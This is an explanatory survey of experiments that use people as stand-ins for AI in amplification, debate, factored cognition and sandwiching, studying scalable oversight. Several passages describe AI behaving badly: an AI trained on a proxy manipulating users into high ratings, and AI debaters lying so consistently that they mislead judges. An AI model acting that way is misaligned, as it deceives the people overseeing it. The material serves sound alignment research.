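# Using humans as stand-ins for AI in amplification and debate experiments

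## Amplification, debate and the roles people can play

Amplification and debate are proposed methods for supervising AI systems that know more than the people responsible for them. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones and gives these to AI helpers. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a person, who picks the winner. Researchers at OpenAI published both proposals in 2018. Language models of the time could not sustain an argument in ordinary prose, so much of the early testing used people as stand-ins for the AI.

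### Supervising a system that knows more

A system that learns needs some signal of how well it is doing. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. In Go, it can be computed automatically from the rules. When the task is labelling a photograph, a person can provide it. Nobody can provide it for the design of a city's transit system, because one person cannot take in enough of the problem to judge the design, and waiting ten years to see how the city fares produces data far too slowly. The usual substitute is a proxy, something easy to measure that roughly tracks what people want, such as users' reported satisfaction. A system trained hard enough on that proxy may learn to manipulate its users into giving high ratings.

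Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI on tasks that the supervisor cannot check unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces the term to a 2016 paper, which used it in a slightly different sense, for making the most of limited human oversight. Current AI agents raise both problems. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that they can act faster than a person can review their work and can work outside the reviewer's expertise. Experiments with stand-ins mostly address the expertise problem. The field has to rely on them more than one might like, because *Comprehension Audits* finds no documented case of a frontier AI developer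 using such oversight protocols in production.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano and colleagues start with a person, H, and an AI assistant, X, whose first answers are random. Training then runs in a loop:

1. H takes a question and writes a sub-question whose answer would help.
2. A copy of X answers the sub-question. H reads the answer, writes another sub-question, and continues for a fixed number of rounds.
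3. H combines what came back into an answer to the original question.
4. X trains on the original question paired with H's final answer, so that it learns to produce in one go what H and several copies of X produced together.
5. The loop starts again, with the improved X in the helpers' seats.

At first the model, X, is no help, so the human, H, answers easy questions alone and X learns to copy the answers. H can then split slightly harder questions into pieces that X can handle, and X learns from the results, so it is always imitating a team a little better than itself. If all goes well, X ends up approximating an enormous team of copies of H. Because human time is expensive, a second model learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers, and this model produces most of the training data. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) defines Amp(M)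 as a human answering a question with access to a model M, and describes amplification as repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M).

Beth Barnes, who studied debate at OpenAI, explained the procedure to Daniel Filan in a 2021 podcast interview using the example of planning a holiday, which extends easily to two levels. Suppose someone is choosing between Alaska and Bali for a January trip, leaving in five weeks. She splits the choice into three questions: which place has the weather she likes, what each trip would cost, and whether she could leave on that date.

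The helper with the last question splits it again, asking whether Bali requires a passport, whether the traveler's passport is still valid, and how quickly it can be renewed. Bali does require one, the traveler's has expired, and renewal takes two weeks with expedited service. The helper combines these answers into "yes, if you order the renewal now". Meanwhile, the helper on costs asks about flights and hotels and reports that Bali costs 400 dollars more. The helper on weather reports that only Bali is warm. The person at the top reads the three short answers and picks Bali.

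The person, not any of the helpers, decided that warmth was worth 400 dollars, and did so when combining their answers. Christiano and colleagues keep a human in the loop because the goal exists only in how the human combines the answers. Over successive rounds of training, X would first learn to answer the smallest questions, such as how long a renewal takes. Later it would answer "could I leave on that date?" in a single step, and eventually the whole holiday question. The tree of sub-questions only generates training data, and the finished model may reach its answers in a quite different way.

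Amplification assumes that a person coordinating several copies of X does better than a single copy. The improvement can be small. X can still learn from a team that does 10% better than one copy, even if the team uses ten times the effort. Christiano and colleagues tested the training loop on five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and X learned them almost as quickly as it did from the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of labelled answers. But a hand-written program did all the splitting, so, as the researchers acknowledged, the experiment didn't show whether people can split up interesting real questions at all.

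### Factored cognition

Factored cognition means solving a complex task through many workers who each see only a small part of it. *Factored Cognition*, a project page by Ought, the non-profit that made the idea its main research programme, introduces it with a thought experiment. It starts with the questions you can answer in 15 minutes at a computer, then supposes that during that time you can hand up to 100 tasks to very fast copies of yourself, each of whom also has 15 minutes of subjective time. Each copy then gets 100 copies of its own. With these two levels, a question gets about 2,500 hours of work while the person at the top spends only 15 minutes on it.

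How useful those hours are depends on how well the thinking can be split into separate parts. In the holiday example, the helper on costs never hears about the passport, so the 400 dollars leaves out the fee for expedited renewal unless someone higher up thinks to add it. A person planning the trip alone would probably catch this without trying. The missing context could matter far more with a physics problem or a long novel, where understanding builds over days.

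Ought wanted this isolation so that it could record thinking as explicit steps in narrow contexts, which a model can learn to imitate. In a progress update, Ought (2018) described web apps for running such experiments with human participants first and expected later experiments to use more automation.

### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei arrived at debate while trying to understand amplification better, and described it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, in a zero-sum game. The purpose is to train agents that, after playing many times, should give answers that would survive a debate without anyone needing to run one.

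In the holiday example, one debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The judge likes warm weather and leans towards Bali. The first debater points out that the passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. If the first has no answer, Bali wins. In theory, the debaters don't need to discuss hotel prices or beaches, because a strong opponent who could have won on hotel prices would have raised them. One line of argument can therefore stand in for the whole tree of possible arguments. As Barnes told Filan, this works only if the losing debater was playing well enough to bring up the relevant criticisms.

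Debate relies on a claim about both people and machines, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical matter that may vary with the setting, but they offer a mathematical reason for hope. Their argument replaces the judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some power of the length of the question q. On its own, H can settle problems in the class P. If an agent proposes a solution x and H only has to check it, H can settle problems in NP, which have the form ∃x H(q, x). If an opponent can answer with a rebuttal y, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which covers a class of problems one level higher. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve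 with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting primes shows where the extra power comes from. Suppose a debater claims to know how many primes there are below a billion. The judge can add and can check whether a single number is prime, but cannot check a billion numbers. So the debater must also state the count for each half of the range. If the total is false, at least one of the half counts is false too, and the opponent points to it. The debater then splits that half, and the process repeats. After about thirty rounds the two sides disagree about whether one particular number is prime, and the judge checks it. A lying debater loses if the opponent can find the false half every time and the judge makes no mistake at the end. Human judges are not programs, and Irving and colleagues call these results only analogies.

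"AI safety via debate" reports an experiment in which an image classifier, rather than a human, was the judge. Two game-playing programs saw an image of a handwritten digit and argued for different labels by revealing one pixel at a time to the classifier. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels chosen in debate. With four pixels, its accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. The original game allows both agents to pick the same answer, but the experimenters assigned one the true label and the other a false one. Experiments with people usually copy this arrangement because people left to choose might both tell the truth out of habit.

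*Trustworthy Agentic AI* still calls the evidence for debate "primarily theoretical", with limited testing at scale. But *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites several smaller experiments in which human judges were used to compare debate with consultancy, a baseline in which a single expert argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

In a simpler method related to debate, one system gives an answer and a critic points out its flaws to the judge. According to Irving and colleagues, a criticism can itself have flaws that the judge cannot see, so it may need its own critic. Continuing to add critics in this way produces a debate.

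### Sandwiching

All of these schemes are meant for situations in which no one can check the answers, which makes them hard to test. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this called sandwiching. The researcher picks a task where a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group supervises the model without help from the experts, who check the result only at the end. For example, people with no medical training would try to get reliable medical advice from a model trained on a great deal of medical text, good and bad, and clinicians would then grade the advice.

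Bowman and colleagues ran a reduced version in which an answer key replaced the experts and the supervisors could only chat with the model. The tasks were specialised exam questions and questions about a long story that participants could look at for five minutes. People with the model's help beat the model alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. The researchers had to drop one of the five participants on each task. The person dropped from the exam questions scored 84% unaided, against 57% for the others, and so already had the knowledge that the model was meant to provide. The design needs an expertise gap, a difference in knowledge or ability between the supervisor and the system, and experimenters learn little about oversight from a participant who closes it.

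### Who plays whom

Bowman and colleagues' experiment used a real model. Most experiments with stand-ins keep the sandwich structure but put a person in the middle, in the model's place. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell proposed this substitution for debate, with two human debaters and a human judge, so that the lessons could be applied to machines later. The table lists the roles in each scheme.

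| Scheme | Role | In the intended system | In a human experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Person who splits the question and combines the answers | A person, and a model that imitates that person | A person |
| Amplification, factored cognition | Worker who answers one part | A copy of the model | A person who sees little beyond that part |
| Debate | Debater | One of two copies of a model | A person who knows more than the judge, often with an assigned side |
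| Critique | Critic | A model that points out flaws | A person who points out flaws |
| Debate, critique | Judge | A person, and a model that imitates the person's verdicts | A person |
| Sandwiching | Non-expert supervisor | A person | A person |
| Sandwiching | Expert who checks the result | Nobody | An expert, or an answer key |

Experiments with human judges study part of the intended system directly, because its judge is either a person or a model that copies a person's verdicts. Human debaters, workers and critics are substitutes for AI models, and some are closer substitutes than others. A human worker is close to what amplification training aims for, because the helper learns by imitating people. A human debater is a more distant substitute, because a debating model learns by winning and nothing in that process keeps it similar to a person.

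Even with a real judge, experimenters have to create the gap between judge and debaters. They can't hire people who surpass the judge as much as a far more capable AI would, so, as Irving and colleagues put it, they replace "thinks better" with "knows more". The debaters have a text, an image or years of study that the judge lacks. The number of people needed also limits which schemes can be acted out. Barnes told Filan that a tree of 30 sub-questions needs 30 different people if nobody is to see the whole, while a debate needs three.

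Experiments with human stand-ins depend on external validity, which is whether a result holds for people, systems and settings outside the experiment. If a procedure lets a person get correct answers from better-informed people, some of whom are trying to mislead, then it should also let a person get correct answers from a better-informed model. Failures are supposed to carry over too, since a more capable model could also find any trick that human debaters can find.

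## The 2019 proposal to replace machine debaters with people

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues spent two pages of a mostly theoretical paper suggesting debate experiments with people in every role. In February 2019, Irving and Amanda Askell, both then at OpenAI, developed the suggestion into a research programme in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They wrote it for psychologists, economists and others who know how to run experiments on people, and said these researchers would need no background in machine learning.

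### The argument for human debaters

The argument starts from the claim that nobody can write human values down as rules. Askell illustrated this in a 2018 talk in London with the rule "do not harm someone needlessly". Pushing a person over while shaking their hand breaks the rule, but pushing them out of the path of a car doesn't. People see the difference at once, but a machine can't learn to see it from the wording of the rule. So an AI system will have to learn values from a very large number of human judgments about particular cases.

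The next premise is that those judgments are unreliable. People have biases, lack specialist knowledge and can't think through a question as large as the design of a transit system. Irving and Askell write that if people always answered accurately, only the machine-learning problems would remain. Since they don't, the system should aim for the answer a person would give after unlimited time to think, with all the relevant knowledge and with their biases pointed out. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. Debate is one attempt to approximate it, by having the AI supply the missing facts and objections.

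Debate should improve the verdicts of a judge who drops a prejudice once someone points it out, but a judge who likes to hear the prejudice confirmed will reward debaters for confirming it, and training will make them better at this. Irving and Askell therefore guess that there is a threshold of ability above which debate improves a judge's conclusions and below which it makes them worse. They call this only an intuition, and concede that the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. If such a threshold exists, researchers need to find out whether people are above it. Irving and Askell also hope that experimenters could find or train "superjudges" who are. Philip Tetlock's forecasting research had found that some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals, and that brief training in probability still improved forecasts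 a year or two later.

Irving and Askell proposed having people play the debaters until machines could. The language models of 2019 weren't good enough to debate in front of a human judge. Researchers could test debate on toy problems, but the human failings that worried Irving and Askell might appear only in ordinary conversation about questions that people care about.

The last step, applying the lessons to machines, is the weakest, and Irving and Askell call it "a hard ask". They put more faith in a finding that one debate format reliably beats another than in a finding that judges are right 90% of the time under some format, which may well not hold when the debaters are advanced AI systems. They also expect to believe failures more readily than successes, because they think alignment gets harder as systems get stronger, so a scheme that fails with human debaters will probably fail with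 stronger systems too. They worry most that a scheme will pass an experiment and still not work.

### The comparison with the Wizard of Oz

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* presents the idea as a variant of the "Wizard of Oz" technique from research on human-computer interaction, in which a person, the wizard, secretly produces the responses of a program that doesn't exist yet. Kelley (2018), in *Wizard of Oz (WoZ)*, recalls coining the name around 1980 as a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins University, while building a calendar program that took typed requests in everyday English. He sat behind a curtain, interpreted whatever the program couldn't, and used what people typed to extend its vocabulary and grammar. After 16 trials the program could recognise more than 90% of the input.

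Kelley's immediate aim was to collect the phrases that users would type. Dahlbäck, Jönsson and Ahrenberg, in *Wizard of Oz Studies* (1993), give a more general reason for the deception. People adapt their language to whoever they are talking to, and they talk differently to a computer than to a person. Recording conversations between people therefore won't show, for instance, whether someone will be polite to a database. Recording people with existing programs won't either, because users quickly learn to work around a program's limits. The researcher needs users who believe they are talking to a machine, and that machine has to seem better than any yet built. Asking participants to pretend doesn't work, because some of the differences, such as how often people use pronouns, are hardly under conscious control.

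The wizard then has to hide that they are human. People type slowly and make spelling mistakes, and a participant who notices will stop believing they are talking to a computer. Dahlbäck and colleagues wrote software that gave the wizard about 40 pages of ready-made replies and a "Wait..." message to send with one click while looking for the right reply.

Wizard of Oz studies and human debate experiments both replace the machine with a person in order to study the human on the other side. A wizard only has to pass as a computer, whereas a human debater has to argue well enough to seriously test the judge. Dahlbäck and colleagues found it extremely difficult for a wizard to consistently imitate a system with less command of language than a person. A debater would have to imitate a system that argues better than any person, so the experiments settle for debaters who know more than the judge.

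Irving and Askell also dropped the secrecy, so the judge knows that both debaters are people. Kelley mentions that some Wizard of Oz studies do the same, so this alone doesn't break with the method. But if people speak differently to machines without noticing, they may also weigh a machine's arguments differently, trusting its fluency more or its motives less. An experiment can't show whether this happens if the judge knows that both debaters are people.

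### Is the winning strategy honest?

Irving and Askell wanted each experiment to answer the question "For a given task and judge, is the winning debate strategy honest?" Showing that honest debaters usually win would not be enough to answer it.

Suppose an experimenter recruits debaters at random, assigns half of them to lie, and finds that the honest side wins 80 debates out of 100. The judges may be good at spotting falsehoods, or the liars may be beginners who, after a month of practice, would have found a trick that works on these judges nearly every time. An AI system trained to win would search for that trick far more persistently than a volunteer. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that Askell used as a comparison, played nearly five million games in training. The experiment therefore has to estimate how judges do against the best lies available, but a random sample of debaters only shows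 how they do against typical ones.

As a remedy, Irving and Askell propose training the debaters before measuring the judges, by letting the debaters practise against each other and keeping those who win. This is slow, and a change of task may mean finding or training new debaters. It also can't fully establish that honesty is the best strategy. One lie that reliably beats the judge is enough to show that the winning strategy is dishonest, but a long run of honest victories covers only the liars who took part. In the 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues had said that an experiment would show honesty to be the best strategy if the honest debater won "against any liar", a standard that no experiment with human debaters can meet.

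People may also be worse at lying than at telling the truth, because they dislike it or rarely practise it. Two mediocre debaters make the experiment noisy, but if only the liar is mediocre, debate looks safer than it is, which is the error Irving and Askell most wanted to avoid.

### Nine conditions for a good task

Much of the difficulty lies in choosing what to debate. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* lists nine conditions:

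1. The experimenters know the true answer, since otherwise they can't score the result.
2. Some false answer is plausible. Askell's example of a bad question was whether it is raining outside, because the judge can look out of the window.
3. The debaters know more than the judge. If they don't, the experimenter might as well ask the judge directly.
4. A complete argument for the answer is too long to fit in the debate. Take a choice between a certain $2 and a gamble that pays $1 with 40% probability and $3 otherwise. One debater can show in a line that the gamble is worth $2.20 on average, and the other has little left to say.
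5. The judge can check some of the facts. Nobody can usefully debate a coin toss that only the debaters saw.
6. There are no tells, meaning human signs of lying that an AI might not show, such as a change in tone of voice or a pause to invent something.
7. There are enough questions, judges and debaters for a statistically significant result.
8. Optionally, the task engages a known bias. In one well-known experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés and found that employers responded differently to otherwise identical ones depending on whether the name sounded white or African American. Would a few rounds of debate about the same résumé argue a judge out of discriminating?
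9. Ideally, the task resembles the scientific, mathematical or ethical questions that people will want AI to answer.

It is hard to meet all of these requirements at once. The experimenter has to know the right answer while the judge is still unsure of it, which rules out easy questions and most of the interesting hard ones. Questions about ethics or prejudice are realistic and engage biases, but people disagree about them, so there is often no answer to score against. The résumé experiment partly avoids this problem, because most people agree that the name shouldn't matter, even if they can't say whom to hire. But the employers in that experiment didn't know they were being studied, and a debate judge would.

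The need for knowledgeable debaters causes the most trouble. Experts are expensive, so there will be few of them and little data. They may also be bad at lying, because few professions outside law, politics and philosophy train people to build a coherent but misleading story. A physicist, for example, may have spent a whole career trying only to be right. Screening for experts who can also lie about their subject shrinks the pool further.

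Irving and Askell suggested running many experiments, each meeting some of the conditions, and starting with artificial tasks before moving to realistic ones. They acknowledged that this would take longer and might miss problems that appear only when several conditions hold together. By 2019 they had informally tried one task of each kind.

### The single-pixel debate

In the artificial task, two debaters argued to a judge about whether a photograph showed a cat or a dog. Only the debaters could see the photograph. One told the truth about the animal and the other lied. They could type whatever they liked and draw rectangles on the image, and the judge saw the rectangles on a blank background. Each debater could also reveal a single pixel to the judge, and these pixels were the only evidence that could not be false.

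A single pixel is almost no evidence of whether a picture contains a cat, but it can settle a sufficiently narrow disagreement. Irving and colleagues give an example in which the honest debater draws a small rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. The liar explains the green as a blade of grass in front of a dog. The honest debater replies that a blade of grass would continue to the top or bottom of the rectangle, where there is no green. Each new lie has to fit the surrounding parts of the picture, and eventually the two sides disagree about the colour of one pixel, which the honest debater can reveal. Often this isn't necessary, because a debater can immediately expose a false claim about a pixel, so leaving the claim unchallenged amounts to conceding it.

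The 2018 paper reports that lying in this game was "extremely difficult" once the players knew how to play, and that the honest side usually won, but it doesn't give the number of games or the win rate. A year later, Irving and Askell were more suspicious of the same informal games because they had noticed that a judge could ruin the game by giving each debater 15 seconds to name as many details of the image as possible. The honest player can read details off the picture, while the liar has to invent an ear, a collar and a background that agree with one another and with everything already said, which most people can't do quickly.

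A rapid-fire round might work well for catching a human liar but be useless against an AI that can produce consistent false details as fast as true ones. Comparisons between formats may therefore not carry over from people to AI. In a trial with people, a format with a rapid-fire round might consistently beat one without it, but that advantage could still vanish if an AI played the liar. An ordinary game puts some of the same pressure on the liar, so nobody can say how many of the honest wins came from the logic of debate and how many from human slowness. Irving and Askell decided not to run a full version of the experiment until people with more experience of experimental design could help.

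The game met most of the other conditions easily. Images are plentiful, the right answer is obvious to anyone who can see them, and a full argument would have to list a huge number of pixels. But the game is very different from the questions that debate is meant for. The 2018 paper acknowledges that someone could accept that debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it would lead anyone to give up a mistaken moral belief.

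### Two debates about theoretical computer science

In a more realistic task, people at OpenAI who knew theoretical computer science debated in front of laypeople. The debaters could quote a little from Wikipedia, but not from any page that answered the question directly.

One debate was about whether two classes of problems, PP and BPP, are probably equal. Both contain yes-or-no problems that a computer can try to solve quickly by making random choices. For BPP, the computer has to be right by a comfortable margin, so that repeating the calculation soon makes an error very unlikely, while for PP it only has to be right more than half the time, by any margin. To avoid unintended cues about who was lying, the experimenters wrote most of the transcript with little input from a layperson and then showed it to several others. The layperson who had been in the room picked the liar.

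The judge had misunderstood the question, so the dishonest debater didn't need a brilliant argument. Because judges said so little, the honest debater never found out about the mistake, which a sentence or two would have corrected. The debate format relied on the honest debater being able to see what the judge believed, and without that the debater was answering objections the judge didn't have.

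In the next debate, the judge could interrupt with questions at any time. The debaters argued about how fast a quantum computer can solve satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any combination of N yes-or-no inputs makes a given circuit output "true". The liar claimed that a known quantum algorithm solves the problem in roughly N² steps, or 10,000 steps for 100 inputs. The honest debater said that the number of steps almost certainly grows exponentially with N. Nobody has proved the answer, but both debaters privately believed the honest debater's answer.

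After many detours, the argument came down to one operation in the liar's algorithm. Each possible state of a quantum system has a number called an amplitude, and the square of that number is the probability of finding the system in that state. The liar's operation subtracted an amount from one amplitude and added it to another. The honest debater used the one Wikipedia sentence the rules allowed to state that the probabilities must always add up to one. A layperson can check that the operation breaks this rule. Amplitudes of 0.8 and 0.6 give probabilities of 0.64 and 0.36, which add up to one. Moving 0.1 from the first amplitude to the second makes both 0.7, and the probabilities then add up to 0.98. The liar answered that a measurement after each step would restore the total. The honest debater replied that the contradiction arises before the measurement, and the debate reached its limit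 there.

Every judge, including those who only read the transcript, identified the honest debater. Irving and Askell warn against treating this as data, and a single debate on an unproved question couldn't show much. The win is also less reassuring than the verdict suggests, because the honest debater admitted at one stage that he would need to have worked through the calculation to know exactly what was wrong with the liar's version. He found a flaw in time, but with a longer or better-constructed falsehood he might have run out of words first. This difficulty became central in the physics debates OpenAI ran next.

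The two debates also exposed a conflict that the list of conditions doesn't mention. If the judge stays silent, they may misunderstand the question without anyone noticing, but talking to the debaters gives them a chance to pick up tells. Showing the transcript to further judges helps only partly, because the first judge's reactions have already shaped the exchange. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) later reduced the problem in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their judges could question the debaters every round but saw neither debater's latest speech until both had submitted one, because liars often took longer to write.

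Time was also a constraint. In an earlier attempt to get the best possible transcript, OpenAI had let debaters take back moves and try others, much as a game-playing program explores different lines. That single debate took many hours, so the quantum debaters could not take back what they had written. This rule made the experiment feasible but moved it further from the optimal play it was meant to imitate.

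### Do language models make human debaters unnecessary?

Motmans, in *Social Scientists in the Quest for AI Alignment*, a student essay from the French business school ESSEC, argues that the original reason for using people no longer applies, because large language models can now play the debaters and social scientists don't have to find and pay experts. This fits with a 2022 chat experiment by Bowman and colleagues, who took it as an encouraging sign that researchers could study oversight with the models they already had.

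The objection is right about the language premise. *This House Debates AI* (2026) describes 100 debates between Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, and 20 experienced human debaters. Independent raters, who did not know which side was the machine, gave the model 51.2% of the wins, and it ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score. Irving and Askell had proposed using human debaters only "until ML systems can participate" in the kind of debates they cared about.

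Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, reversed the 2019 substitution by using weaker models as stand-ins for the human judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests caution about this substitution. In five experiments with 507 participants, debate helped people correct their judgments about scientific and technological discoveries that call for expert knowledge. In more than 40 experiments with weaker models as judges, most settings brought no comparable gain, and in some the models became less accurate. Researchers who want to know how people respond to debate therefore still have to recruit human judges, as Irving and Askell argued, but this does not justify using human debaters.

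The case for human debaters has to rest on how well they argue. For their main experiment in 2023, Michael and colleagues recruited from New York University's debate team because they wanted the strongest debaters they could get. When they later tried GPT-4 as a debater, debate did no better than consultancy, and they suggested that the model might not yet match people at argument or deception. The Llama result considerably weakens the case for people but doesn't eliminate it, because persuading raters in an Oxford-style debate is a different skill from defending a false answer against an opponent who can quote the text.

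A present-day model that plays a debater is also a stand-in, because the systems Irving and Askell had in mind would know far more than their judges and reason far better. Researchers can train the model to win by running it through many thousands of debates, which they can't do with a student debater. But they still have to infer from its behaviour how a more capable successor would behave.

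## Ought's teams of people with limited context

Acting out an amplification tree requires a different person for each sub-question. Between 2018 and early 2020, the non-profit Ought recruited and organised teams to do this. It wanted to know whether people can answer difficult questions by dividing the thinking among "individual agents who don't know the big picture" (Ought, 2018).

In amplification, those agents would be calls to a model. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* replaces the model with a person and describes the arrangement as an algorithm, f(x, n). The input x is the task, and n is the number of times the algorithm may call on a human worker, H, who has 15 minutes for each job. Factored cognition is useful only if the answers keep improving as n grows, even though no H gets more than 15 minutes. Ought never managed to show such an improvement, and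 researchers disagree about how much that counts against amplification.

### Ninety seconds per question

In late 2018 Ought held seven one-hour online sessions, about one a week, using a web app called Mosaic. Each session had 7 to 10 participants, who came from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In all but one session they worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test. The app showed a participant one question and usually gave them 90 seconds to answer it or write sub-questions for others to answer.

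A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took a team at least one to two hours, roughly twelve times as long. The sessions lasted an hour, including time spent discussing strategy, so the teams finished few of the questions they started. Ought was confident that the same people could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time. It tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and suspected that the sessions hadn't yet reached the difficult part.

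The organisers found that the 90-second limit forced people to divide the work but also made them frantic. A limit on text, such as 400 characters in and 400 out, would keep each person's context just as small without rushing them. The organisers also introduced "oracles", participants who had all the background and unlimited time. An oracle answered any sub-question that a team could obviously have split up, so the team could spend its hour on those it might not be able to split. This made trees of sub-questions practical, but a team that succeeds with an oracle's help has shown that it can solve the question only if the organisers were right that it could have handled the parts it skipped.

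### Programming in relay

In a parallel project, Ben Goldhaber at Ought dropped the tree structure and let people pass on whatever information they liked. Each player had ten minutes to work on a programming puzzle, with a shared document for notes and a code editor. The next player then took over the notes and the code, and so on until someone produced the right answer. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website whose problems require some mathematical insight and a working program. One of the simpler ones is to find how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers.

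Ought reported that 98 people had signed up by the end of 2018. They had spent about 47 hours in total on 281 attempts at 40 problems and had solved four of the problems.

That success rate looks worse than it is, because many of the chains stopped before they had used as much time as a slow programmer would have needed alone. A player working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes for one of these problems. The 281 attempts come to about seven per problem, or 70 minutes, and 15 of the 40 problems had fewer than five.

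Some chains worked well. On one puzzle, three players in a row built on each other's work and found the answer within half an hour. On another, 13 turns produced an answer that was off by 0.00000001, which still counted as a failure. The longest chain, with 41 players, made real progress but never fixed a line of the program that recorded the first digit of a number wrongly. Finding the error required understanding both the problem and everyone else's code, which nobody could do in ten minutes.

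One player recalled sometimes opening a ten-page document and spending the whole turn reading it. This player's turns went best when someone earlier had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a programmer can do without knowing what the test is for. Relay did contain factored cognition in this sense, but only when an earlier player had thought of a good way to divide the problem and written it down clearly.

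Ought could not say whether the failures came from dividing the work. Some players wouldn't have solved the puzzles even with unlimited time. Most were strangers to one another and couldn't trust the code they inherited. Players also needed several turns to learn that the best contribution is often to tidy up for the next person rather than push ahead. The experiment had no comparison group of people working alone, so the success rate of four in 40 is hard to interpret.

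### From finding answers to checking them

In March 2019 Ought began asking teams to judge answers rather than produce them. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) illustrates the change with the task of listing the nouns in a sentence. Participants had previously worked together on the list, but after the change they decided which of two proposed answers was better.

There were good reasons to switch from having teams write answers to having them compare answers. Checking is often easier than solving, as with a finished Sudoku, and it is wasteful to have a team reconstruct an answer from small pieces if an expert or a trained model can already give it. Comparing answers also suits machine learning better because it can supply a reward, whereas written answers give a model something to imitate but no measure of how bad an imperfect imitation is. Andreas Stuhlmüller, a co-founder of Ought, described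 the change as a move from amplification by imitation to amplification by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

The new experiments combined a tree with something close to debate. A judge had to say what a reviewer for the music magazine Pitchfork thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters, so never saw the whole review. Two experts who had read it proposed different answers, one honest and one dishonest. The judge could ask them up to six questions. Each question started a new game, in which a different judge had to decide which expert's reply was honest and could ask further questions. The process ended with judges who decided without asking any questions. The experts could make any argument but could not misquote the review.

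Ought found that these trees also became unmanageable. In an extreme case, 22 participants worked through 195 assignments on 42 sub-questions for more than two months without anyone choosing an answer to the original question. Ought then tried a shortcut that debate also relies on, a rule under which the two experts agreed on a single path down the tree and accepted each other's answers everywhere else.

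Even careful participants occasionally misread a question, and one mistake in a tree can let the dishonest expert win. Ought therefore gave the same job to several people and combined their verdicts. It had also expected good questioning strategies to emerge once enough people were playing to win, but the players mostly found tactics suited to these particular rules and to music reviews.

By October 2019 Ought had decided that its own staff should design the strategies and test them on trees with a single layer. One strategy, which Paul Christiano and William Saunders had proposed, was to ask both experts what procedure the judge should use to choose between them, and then follow it. Another was to require a complete argument in a standard format at the start, so judges could check it piece by piece. Ought's last published experiment with human teams resembled this second strategy.

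### Film reviews, one step at a time

Saunders, Rachbach and colleagues at Ought published the write-up, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, in January 2020. In *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, Evans (2020) presented the work as a way to learn whether amplification, debate and related approaches are viable.

An expert read a randomly chosen Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it. The claim could be true or false, but the expert had to be at least 90% sure which. The expert then built the best argument for the claim, even if it was false, using subclaims supported by short quotes from the review. A second expert who had also read the review tried to undermine each step using only further quotes.

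Each of these "claim trees" came in three versions, and none of the judges read the review. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim, and at depth 1 they also saw quotes for and against it. Depth 2 added a layer of subclaims between the claim and the quotes. Each judge then saw only one step of the argument, whereas a judge in a debate sees the whole argument. Some judges saw a subclaim with its quotes and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim and the subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was to be true if all the subclaims were.

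At least four people judged each step. A step passed if a chosen percentile of their estimates was above a chosen threshold. The main claim counted as true only if every step passed.

One of the trees, in simplified form, had as its main claim that the reviewer was glad the film's political statement had spread around the world even though China had banned the film. The expert supported it with four subclaims about the reviewer, who supposedly:

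1. emphasises the film's political statements about the interpretation of Chinese history;
2. emphasises its criticism of Chinese Communism;
3. describes its politically charged reception;
4. expresses excitement that the film is spreading despite the ban.

That makes five steps to judge, one for each of the four subclaims and one for the move from the subclaims to the main claim. Suppose all four subclaims pass, and four judges rate the last step at 10%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The verdict then depends on which percentile of the ratings is compared with the threshold. The 25th percentile is 55%, so the step passes with a threshold of 50% and the main claim counts as true. The 1st percentile is 11.8%, barely above the lowest rating, so the step fails even with a threshold of 23%.

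In this invented example, the judge who said 10% would have been right. The reviewer was excited about the spread of the film's artistic take on history, but nothing in the four subclaims shows that the reviewer was particularly pleased with its political statement. In the real experiment, the judges overlooked this gap.

Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 51 trees. In 49 of these, 24 with true main claims and 25 with false ones, every step had enough judgments for analysis. The depth-2 versions of these 49 trees had 207 steps in total, which received 1,552 of the judgments. Participants who had to guess from the main claim alone were right for only 20 of the 51 trees, so the claims by themselves did not reveal whether they were true.

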